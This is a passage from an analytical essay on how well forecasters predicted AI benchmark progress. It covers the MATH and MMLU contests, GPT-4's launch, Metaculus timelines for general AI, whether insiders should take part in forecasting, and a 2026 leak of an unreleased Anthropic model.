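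Lifland's forecasts on other questions suggest that he would have made the tail too short even without the contest website's limits on his curves. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland (2022) reviews his numerical forecasts on Metaculus, where he could draw much wider curves. Too many of the results were in the least likely 5% of his distributions. His yes-or-no forecasts did not have this problem, and nearly everything he had called very unlikely did not happen. He suggests that forecasters routinely add a very wide curve with a small weight to cover possibilities they haven't thought of.

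Another contestant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that the website displayed the current scores next to the forecasts. He suspected this was a further flaw, since it may have led less informed people to forecast scores close to the current ones. This effect is harder to rule out for MATH because the current score was so low.

### Did the forecasters try hard enough?

The prizes were small. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so each could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's question. If the $3,000 for 2022 was split equally among the six topics, the MATH question was worth only $500, or about $8 a person. Few people would do hours of research for that, although some might do it for their reputation or out of interest.

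Steinhardt could check this explanation because he had also paid Samotsvety Forecasting about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores. The team had come first in two seasons of a forecasting tournament, and he chose it for its record and its interest in AI. Because he paid a high hourly rate and the team used software that allowed distributions of any shape, neither low pay nor a limit on the distribution's width can explain its errors.

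Samotsvety forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team gave about a 25% chance to a score that high by 2026. Since a record score cannot fall, the team's probability of the same score by June 2022 could not have been more than 25%, and it was presumably much smaller. Spreading the 25% evenly over five years would give 5% per year, but this is only a rough guide because Samotsvety did not publish a 2022 figure with this forecast.

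The evidence from Lifland and Samotsvety overlaps because Lifland was on the team. If its members shared an assumption about how hard mathematics is for language models, they could all have been wrong for the same reason. The Samotsvety forecast is still good evidence that more money and a better tool would not have been enough to produce an accurate forecast. Steinhardt later conceded that the Hypermind contestants had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough, but said the AI-focused forecasters he hired as a check were surprised too.

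Lifland's ranking also suggests that the errors were widespread. He came 70th out of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, slightly above average, even though he had missed badly on both MATH and MMLU.

### The missing forecasts from researchers

Steinhardt had only indirect evidence for his belief that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants, and he became less confident in it a year later. By then, AI experts had made formal forecasts of MATH scores in a separate 2022 tournament, and they seemed to be doing better than the generalist superforecasters. Steinhardt offers two explanations. Experts who agree to register forecasts may be better informed than those who don't. Experts may also think harder when writing down a number, with a small reward for accuracy, than in a hallway chat.

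Either explanation weakens the claim that Minerva surprised the whole field. In 2021, a researcher who had spent a few hours on the question and knew which methods other laboratories were working on might have given a much higher forecast than Steinhardt's colleagues did in conversation, but there is now no way to check. The contest shows that its participants and several hired specialists were surprised, but little about researchers in general.

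### A precedent for fast progress

The contestants might have come closer if they had looked at how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. After the results, the AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that the record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. The record on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in 16 months. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so with hindsight.

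Lifland agrees that he neglected such precedents, and he cites SuperGLUE too, a set of language-understanding tasks on which models beat the human score in about a year and a half. He also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 attracted so many of them to language models.

These examples suggest that the 12.7% forecast should have had a much longer upper tail. Few teams had yet attempted MATH, so a low score was weak evidence about what a serious attempt could achieve. The examples don't prove that a good forecaster would have expected 50%, because Evans and Lifland picked them after Minerva had succeeded. A fair comparison would include the benchmarks on which scores stayed low for years.

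Because of the result, Lifland also moved his forecast for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from about 2047 to 2033. Partly for the same reason, he raised his estimate of the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. He describes his method as brittle, because he adjusted his forecasts by intuition according to how surprised he was, without a clear model of which abilities were still missing. In the terms of the previous section, the result had a high surprisal, but he had no agreed hypotheses from which to calculate the Bayesian surprise.

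His new date was still much too late. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, according to Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

After the first round, Steinhardt urged other researchers to register forecasts, and on 17 July 2022 he published his own for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making first estimates, and then discussing and revising them.

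Under the question's rules, a model could write out its working and could train on anything except the test questions. The company did not have to release the model, but the score had to appear in a published paper or an official company statement. Steinhardt was to settle unclear cases, and he acknowledged that it was "a bit sketchy" to judge a question he was also forecasting.

The group's main approach was to list improvements that someone could make to Minerva and estimate how many points each would add.

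- **Better voting:** 8 points was easy to imagine, and 25 was possible. Among 256 attempts by the 62-billion-parameter version, at least one was correct, with sound reasoning, on 68% or more of the problems. A majority vote picked the right answer on only about 43%.
- **More training on mathematics:** about 5 points. Google had trained the largest version on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) it had collected.
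- **Better chain-of-thought methods:** 3 to 5 points, or perhaps 10.
- **A better-trained base model:** about 4 points, if anyone paid for it.
- **A larger model:** a couple of points.
- **Better text collection:** perhaps a small gain.

The estimate for a better-trained base model shows how the group used published results. Chinchilla, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Steinhardt judged that a model trained in Chinchilla's way would be about as good as a PaLM-style model four times its size. Minerva had gained 7 points on MATH from an 8.7-fold increase in size. If every doubling adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase adds

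$$7 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 8.7} \approx 4.5$$

and Steinhardt put the gain at about 4.

He did not expect all of these improvements to happen. If a large organisation made a serious effort, he gave a 25% chance of a gain under 14 points, a 50% chance of a gain under 21, and an 80% chance of a gain under 28. The median gain would bring the score to 71%.

His second estimate came from the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would take it to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks often slowed after a first large jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which again gave 71%. The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly the whole rise had come from Minerva, so the monthly rate averaged over a single jump, and the 60% was a guess.

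Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would improve the record. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is *e*<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%. He guessed that major work on mathematics appeared about 1.1 times a year, which gave a 33% chance of a year with none. If the two kinds of advance were independent, the chance that neither would appear was 6%. He doubled this to about 12%, because a slow year in one area would probably be slow in the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH or use Minerva's methods.

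He combined these estimates by intuition and moved the result up a little because he had underestimated progress before. This gave a median of 71%. He then saw that the Metaculus community's median was 74% and raised his to 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. Hypermind's median was 64.1%.

### The 2023 result and the audit of his reasons

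The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues achieved with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics. The score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution.

The Metaculus community's median was 4.4 points too high, Steinhardt's was 3.4 points too high, and Hypermind's July median was 5.5 points too low. Steinhardt nevertheless judged Hypermind's MATH forecast the best of the three, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. The Hypermind contestants had some advantages, since their question stayed open until 14 August and by then they could read Steinhardt's published reasoning.

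A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons, so Steinhardt also checked his list of improvements against what had happened.

| Source of improvement | Steinhardt's estimate in 2022 (points) | Steinhardt's estimate in 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
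| Better-trained base model | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

The 2023 figures add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. Steinhardt named most of the important causes and got several of their sizes about right. He overlooked that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some ways. Lightman and colleagues used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Steinhardt rated his reasoning "good but not great".

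The right-hand column contains Steinhardt's estimates, because OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to separate the effects of its size, data and training. The largest is 8 points for chain-of-thought methods. Lightman and colleagues had trained their model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, only to make the format consistent. In another study, a similar technique had raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, from 74% to 82%, and Steinhardt assumed that it did about the same on MATH. He had also been thinking of better prompts when he wrote his 2022 list. His audit therefore shows that his reasons were plausible, but it cannot confirm each one.

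The zero for voting depends on the question's rules. Lightman and colleagues had a better way of choosing among a model's attempts, which added about 10 points, but they had developed it with data that the rules did not allow. If the rules had permitted it, the answer would have been about 80%, roughly the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The forecast would still have looked reasonable, but he would have seemed to underestimate progress rather than overestimate it.

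Calculators caused a similar dispute. In August 2023, soon after the deadline, a commenter pointed to a paper in which GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool that runs code. One of the creators of MATH replied that such results should not count. Some of the problems come from a competition in which a short program can try all 1,000 possible answers, and the students who took the test worked without calculators. But the published rules did not mention calculators, and Steinhardt had treated them in 2022 as a legitimate way to raise the score. Forecasters who read the rules differently were, in effect, predicting different quantities.

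### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Readers can judge the crowd's 2021 forecasts for the last two years without an official answer. Metaculus's own version of the MATH question, which had the same deadlines, was still unresolved in October 2025. But Barnett's separate question had already resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Because a record score never falls, the record on 30 June 2025 must have been at least that high, unless the two questions treat calculators differently.

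| Date | Hypermind forecast, 2021 | Metaculus forecast, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | 83% | Between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

The 2021 forecast for 2025, which Steinhardt had found hard to believe because it was so high, was at least 43 points too low. The result was also far outside the crowd's range of 40% to 60%. On the logit scale, the miss was at least 2.82, compared with 1.94 for the forecast for 2022. The forecast for 2024 was at least 39 points too low. Forecasting Research reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual 2024 result a probability of 9.3% and domain experts gave it 21.4%.

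The four yearly misses are little more than one piece of evidence that the 2021 crowd was too cautious. Contestants made all four forecasts at the same time, probably with the same view of how hard MATH was, so once Minerva scored 50.3%, the later forecasts were almost certain to be too low as well.

The July 2022 Metaculus forecasts are a better test of what people could predict after seeing Minerva. The community's median forecast for 2025 was 88%. Less than a year earlier, the Hypermind crowd had forecast 52%. The Metaculus median was at least 6.8 points too low. On the logit scale, that is an error of at least 0.91, about a third of the Hypermind crowd's. The Metaculus median for 2023 was too high.

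## GPT-4 in March 2023: forecasts, hype and the result

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model scored 86.4% on MMLU, where the previous record was 75.2%. Some people had recorded numerical forecasts of the top MMLU score months earlier, while many others had spread rumours, warnings and predictions without probabilities. Even among the recorded forecasts, how surprising the score was depends on which forecast is used.

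### What GPT-4 scored

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on seven language benchmarks with the best earlier scores, including those of systems tuned for a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier result | GPT-4 | Margin (points) | Margin (logit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 70.0 | 75.2 | 86.4 | +11.2 | +0.74 |
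| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 86.5 | 96.3 | +9.8 | +1.40 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 85.5 | 85.6 | 95.3 | +9.7 | +1.23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 87.3 | 92.0 | +4.7 | +0.51 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 85.1 | 87.5 | +2.4 | +0.20 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | +1.2 | +0.05 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 | −7.5 | −0.59 |

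The GSM8K score warrants some caution because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 did not set a new record on DROP.

The largest margin in points is on MMLU. Steinhardt chose that benchmark for his contest in 2021, long before anyone knew where GPT-4 would do well, so it was not picked afterwards to make GPT-4 look surprising. If he had asked about DROP instead, GPT-4 would not have changed the answer.

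### Three forecasts of one number

In July 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla had the highest MMLU score, 67.5%. As with MATH, Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and Hypermind's contestants all forecast the best score by 30 June 2023.

| Forecaster | Median, July 2022 | GPT-4's score minus median (points) | Gap (logit scale) | Position of 86.4% in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 72.5% | +13.9 | +0.88 | Far above the whole distribution |
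| Steinhardt | About 83% | +3.4 | +0.26 | 66th percentile |
| Metaculus | About 83% | +3.4 | +0.26 | Similar to Steinhardt's |

Steinhardt had put the chance of a score at least as high as GPT-4's at roughly one in three, so the result was unsurprising given his forecast. The Hypermind crowd had considered such a score nearly impossible.

The distance between the medians explains only part of this. If Steinhardt's distribution were normal, a result 3.4 points above the median and at the 66th percentile would imply a standard deviation of about 8 points. A curve of the same width centred on Hypermind's 72.5% would put 86.4% at about the 95th percentile, a clear miss but still possible. With half that width, the chance of a score that high falls to about 1 in 2,700. The Hypermind contestants were therefore both too low and overconfident, as they had been on MATH and MMLU the year before.

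Steinhardt's reasoning shows where the higher median came from. Minerva had scored about 75% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla. A model with Chinchilla's scores elsewhere and Minerva's scores on those subjects would gain

$$(75 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} \approx 6.7$$

points, which takes the total to 74.2%. Nobody had built such a model, but Steinhardt thought it 65% likely that somebody would within the year. Hypermind's median was lower than the score that developers could have reached by combining two methods they already had, and he said publicly at the time that it seemed too low.

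Starting from 74.2%, he made two estimates. Other foreseeable improvements might add 5 points, giving 79.2%. Alternatively, the record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and a year at three quarters of that rate would add 10.8 points, giving 85%. He settled on a median near 83%.

The second calculation is generous because it adds a full year of the usual progress to a score that already includes an improvement nobody had made yet. Starting from the actual record of 67.5%, the same rate gives only 78.3%. His median was close to the result partly because he chose the higher starting point.

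His reasons held up fairly well. He expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, especially larger scale, and GPT-4 fits that. He also counted on better chain-of-thought prompting and gave a 20% chance to models that look up information. OpenAI used neither for the MMLU result, only a prompt with five sample questions, so scale and training contributed more than he had allowed for.

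How accurate the forecasts looked depended as much on the launch date as on the model's quality. On 13 March 2023 the record was still the 75.2% that Google had reached with a tuned version of PaLM. That was 2.7 points above Hypermind's median and almost 8 below Steinhardt's. If the question had resolved that day, Hypermind's forecast would have looked the best of the three.

Each forecast thus combined the chance that a much better model would appear in time with a guess about how good it would be. Steinhardt had allowed for a year without a new record-setting language model. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Metaculus gave it a 50% chance of coming out by May and about 93% by the end of the year, according to the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions*.

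### Rumours and warnings

Most talk about GPT-4 before the launch was not about benchmark scores. One popular rumour gave the model 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI has never confirmed a figure and left the model's size out of its report, citing competition and safety. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, a review by the February post's writer of his own predictions, estimates between 300 billion and 1 trillion parameters. If that estimate is right, the rumoured figure was at least 100 times too high.

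The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was implausible even before the release. Developers who follow Chinchilla's recipe train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model that size would need about 2,000 trillion tokens. The *Retrospective* treats 1 to 10 trillion as the plausible range for GPT-4.

In a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people hoping for too much from GPT-4 would be disappointed.

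Neither the rumour nor the warning is a forecast distribution, so nobody can use them to calculate how surprising the MMLU result was. The rumour was about the model's size, and turning it into a predicted score requires assumptions about how performance grows with size. It also had no probability attached, and the people who repeated it may have believed it fully, partly or not at all. Their repetitions do not count as separate forecasts, and a less dramatic guess about GPT-4's size would not have spread so far.

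Altman's warning is better evidence of public expectations than of the model's quality. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so he knew roughly how good it was, and he evidently thought some people expected more. But he might have said the same about an excellent model, because expectations had become so extreme and because a company gains when its product beats them. Suppose an observer thought Altman was 80% likely to give such a warning if GPT-4 was weak and 60% likely if it was strong. If the observer started with a 50% probability that the model was strong, the warning should have lowered it only to 43%.

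Informal predictions are more useful when they are specific. Altman had told an online meetup that GPT-4 would handle only text, would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and would accept longer inputs. He was right about longer inputs but wrong about text, since GPT-4 also accepts images. His claim about size remains unsettled.

A sceptical blog post, *gpt-4 prediction*, forecast that the model wouldn't be very useful. "Very useful" has no threshold, so nobody can score the forecast. OpenAI found that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. That result measures improvement over GPT-3.5, and a reader could cite it for or against the forecast.

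The post's supporting argument, which is easier to test, was that language models acquire abilities in an order with little relation to how hard people find them. GPT-3 learned to translate well at a smaller scale than it needed for simple arithmetic, and its successors still could not read Morse code. GPT-4's exam results are uneven in this way. It earned the top grade in Advanced Placement biology, an exam for American high-school students, but scored below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150, lower than GPT-3.5's 36.

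### Predictions from smaller models

OpenAI had made its own forecasts, using a method that outsiders could copy only roughly. Its engineers could not afford to train a model of GPT-4's size many times to tune its settings, so they wanted to use much smaller models to predict how it would turn out.

Their first target was the final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. It is the model's average surprisal, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI fitted this curve to the smaller models:

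$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If *b* were −0.1, 10,000 times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by 60%.

The engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. They tested the prediction on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. A curve fitted to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted the loss with high accuracy.

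A low loss does not show what a model can do, so they also predicted results on HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions and a program tests them. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's many attempts that work. OpenAI found that the following relation held approximately across its models:

$$-\text{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the average over a set of problems *P*, and α and *k* are positive constants. As compute grows, the right side approaches zero and the pass rates approach 100%. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of a problem's pass rate changes the average by the same amount, whether from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

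The engineers registered these predictions before training ended. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is strong evidence that some measures of a model improve smoothly with compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could foresee GPT-4's abilities in general. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made others that failed. The method also works only on problems that every smaller model solves at least occasionally, so it cannot forecast abilities that only a large model has. The report contains no forecast for MMLU, so it does not show whether GPT-4's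 score of 86.4% surprised OpenAI.

OpenAI did report one task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of the outcome. The task came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so a forecaster who extrapolated would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

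Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU are hard to extrapolate for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25, so it chooses the wrong one. A larger model gives the right answer 0.30. It answers correctly if the wrong answer's probability has risen to 0.28, but not if it has risen to 0.33. A smooth trend in the right answer's probability therefore does not determine the score.

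*GPT-4 Predictions* forecast GPT-4's MMLU score without OpenAI's data. It estimated the model's compute, used published scaling laws to convert that into a loss of 1.87 per word, and then used a straight line fitted to older models to convert the loss into an MMLU score. The forecast was 79.4%, 7 points below GPT-4's actual score.

He had assumed that GPT-4 would contain no major algorithmic advances, and he put its compute at 5.63 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Epoch AI's estimate is about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly four times as much. But the last step, converting loss to an MMLU score, may be the most fragile. When he reversed his method after the launch, he found that a score of 86.4% corresponded to a loss of about 1.85. A difference of about 1% in loss corresponded to 7 points on MMLU, so even an excellent forecast of the loss would have left the score uncertain.

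The *Retrospective* called the forecast of 79.4 fairly accurate because it was within 8.1% of GPT-4's score of 86.4. A commenter objected that the forecast implied about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made (20.6% wrong answers against 13.6%). The writer replied that nobody could have known in advance that the score would be so near the ceiling. His formula is standard, but the commenter's measure is better for comparing forecasts of high scores. By that measure, Steinhardt expected 25% more mistakes than GPT-4 made, and Hypermind expected twice as many.

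### The bar exam and the choice of comparison group

The most famous result of the launch came from a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers, rather than from a benchmark. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. These percentiles rank the models against people, so they are not outcome percentiles.

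Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked the 90th-percentile claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023). He found that the figure seemed to match results from the exam's February sittings in Illinois. Many February test-takers failed the exam the previous July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Compared with first-time test-takers, he estimated that GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

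VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile rejected his conclusion. Both sides accepted a score of nearly 300 but disagreed about which people to compare the model with.

The choice of comparison group changes how large the advance looks. OpenAI's figures show a rise of 80 percentile points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Martínez notes was far more than on any other exam. If GPT-4 belongs below the 69th percentile, the rise must be smaller than 69 points, even if GPT-3.5 scored below every candidate. An observer who expected a new model to do about as well as a typical candidate should have been very surprised by OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4, but only mildly surprised by Martínez's estimate for first-time candidates. A forecast of the raw score would have avoided the problem, because the gain of 85 marks does not depend on the comparison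 group.

### How far beliefs about general AI moved

Forecasts on the Metaculus website show how people's broader expectations changed around the launch. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would pass a set of tests. These include exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and answering the mathematics section of the SAT, a college-entrance exam, from images of the questions. A separate Metaculus question about general AI has harder tests, such as holding a two-hour conversation with experienced questioners and assembling a model car.

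Several writers recorded the first question's median as it changed. The readings up to 2021 come from a comment on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, and most of those for 2022 come from a blogger's log, *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the October 2022 figure, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives the figure from ten days after GPT-4's release.

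| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | About 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 25 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | 10.6 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 6.6 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 4.9 |
| 24 March 2023 | Around mid-2025 | Just over 2 |

The largest change came before the release of either ChatGPT or GPT-4, when the median moved about 18 years closer between October 2021 and June 2022. Commenters suggested that this was caused by the strong models Google and DeepMind presented in spring 2022, including PaLM and Chinchilla. The median for the harder question also moved closer before either release. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published soon after GPT-4's release, puts that median at mid-2057 about a year before publication.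 By the end of October 2022 it was 2040.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later, the median forecast for weakly general AI was between 2 and 14 months earlier than at the end of October, depending on where in 2028 the October median fell. This was a small change for a median that had moved by five months in under three hours on 19 April. The blogger who kept the log concluded that if ChatGPT had changed the forecast at all, it was "not by much". Forecasters who followed AI closely had less reason to react than the public because OpenAI had already offered similar models to programmers.

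The median moved more than two years closer between 9 December and 24 March. The Decoder's figure of January 2026 implies a change of 21 months. Either way, the expected wait fell by about half, but the fall cannot all be attributed to GPT-4. In the same period, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time and Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine. Without a reading from just before 14 March, the fall since December is only an upper limit on GPT-4's effect. The median for the harder question also fell, from 2040 to about 2033, over a period that included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

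Forecasters learned more from GPT-4's release than its MMLU score, which was only a few points above the Metaculus crowd's forecast and seems too small a surprise to explain a shift of this size. The model could read images, which Altman had earlier ruled out, and it scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics. Both facts bear directly on one of the four tests in the question. The model also arrived somewhat earlier than the median forecast.

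Part of the movement may reflect a change in who was forecasting. The number of people answering the question grew from about 20 to 747 over three years, according to The Decoder. If newcomers are more optimistic about AI progress, the median can fall without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

Some readers extrapolated the falling medians. One commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the harder question's forecasts and found that they were dropping by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. With only the data from 2022 onwards, the drop was 16 years per year and the two would match on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without such a system. If forecasters could have foreseen the fall, conservation of expected evidence would have required them to lower their medians at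 once.

By late October 2025 the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved later, to 17 October 2027. That was about two years later than the March 2023 forecast and within two weeks of the forecast made nine days after ChatGPT's release. Some of that shift was automatic, because each month without such a system rules out the earliest dates.

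## Leaks, rumours and insiders before a launch

A company knows how good its new model is long before the public does. When training ends, its staff run the benchmarks. The company then often lets a few outside testers and customers try the model in confidence. Rumours spread and traders bet on the launch date before the company publishes the scores. People adjust their expectations at each stage, so only part of the total surprise is left for release day.

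### Splitting a surprise into stages

Suppose that a year before a launch, forecasters expect a benchmark score of 70%. After a leak they expect 78%, and on the eve of the launch they expect 82%. The model then scores 86%. The total gap is the sum of the steps:

$$86 - 70 = (78 - 70) + (82 - 78) + (86 - 82) = 8 + 4 + 4 = 16$$

The release-day surprise is the last 4 points. Someone who had followed the news and then treated all 16 points as new on release day would count 12 of them twice.

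Forecasters also become surer as a launch approaches. The table assumes normal curves whose standard deviations shrink from 10 points to 4.

| Time of forecast | Median | Standard deviation | Gap to the result (points) | Gap (standard deviations) | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before | 70 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 95 |
| After the leak | 78 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 91 |
| Eve of the launch | 82 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 84 |

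The gap between forecast and result falls by three quarters in points but by only a little more than a third in standard deviations. A 4-point miss is more surprising just before a launch than a year earlier, because forecasters express more confidence by then.

The steps can also have opposite signs. If rumours had raised the final forecast to 90%, the same score of 86% would have been 16 points above the year-ahead forecast and 4 points below the final one. One commentator could then correctly say that progress had been faster than expected, and another that the launch was a disappointment.

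### GPT-4's seven months of secrecy

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The July 2022 forecasts of MMLU scores were therefore made just before anyone could have tested the finished model. GPT-4 scored 3.4 points above the July Metaculus median. An analyst would need the Metaculus median from 13 March 2023 to find out how much of this gap remained on release day, but Steinhardt's review covers only the forecasts from the previous summer.

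The blogger's forecast from February 2023 is closer to the launch, but it came from a different person using a different method, so it doesn't show how expectations had changed since July. The score was no surprise on release day to people who had already seen it.

One of those people competed in both Steinhardt's Hypermind contest and a separate 2022 tournament on global risks. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 review, this contestant reported withdrawing from the MMLU question, among others, after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public. The global-risks tournament asked for the best MMLU score by 2024, so anyone who knew GPT-4's score and expected OpenAI to publish it could have ruled out every lower answer.

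### Should insiders forecast?

Another reader thought the contestant should have taken part, arguing that a prediction market is not a stock market, that insider trading in one is "highly encouraged", and that more accurate predictions are better. A third reader strongly disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's employees and early testers have promised to keep its secrets, and that a bet reveals a secret just as a conversation does. On this view, the bet wrongs the person who shared the information in confidence, and the benefit to the market does not excuse it.

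The two arguments are compatible, since an insider's forecast can improve a market and also break a promise. Which matters more depends partly on the purpose of the forecast. An insider's number would help a government that wants to know what the next model will be able to do, but it would hinder a researcher who wants to know whether outsiders could have foreseen the result, because the forecast would then measure how much had leaked. On Hypermind, an insider would also have won money from contestants who had no way of knowing the answer.

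If the best-informed people withdraw from forecasting, the recorded forecasts will understate what specialists knew, and the release will look more surprising to people in the field than it was.

The way a platform combines forecasts affects how much damage an insider can do. The Metaculus community prediction is a median, so one insider among 60 forecasters barely moves it. In a market, an insider can keep buying until the price reflects what they know or they run out of money.

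### The Claude Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 the public learned about an unreleased Anthropic model from the company's draft announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting. After Nolan's magazine, Fortune, contacted Anthropic, the company closed the store to the public and blamed human error.

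The draft called the model Claude Mythos and also used the name Capybara for a new tier above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest type of model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that the two names came from two versions of the post, which were otherwise identical. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was expensive to run and had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software against attacks.

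The passages Fortune published contain no benchmark figures, so a forecaster had to estimate probabilities from the wording. Praise is weak evidence because companies praise nearly every model they release. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the next model will be far above the trend. If a draft would contain such praise 90% of the time for an exceptional model and 60% of the time for an ordinary one, reading the praise should raise the forecast only to 39%.

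The release plan is better evidence, because a company loses sales by holding back a model and has little reason to do so for an ordinary one. If Anthropic would restrict an exceptional model half the time and an ordinary one a tenth of the time, the plan alone should raise the forecaster's probability that the model is exceptional from 30% to 68%. These probabilities are illustrative. The two clues also come from one document, so multiplying their effects would overstate the evidence.

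Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it "a step change". The statement showed that the leak was genuine, but not how large the improvement was.

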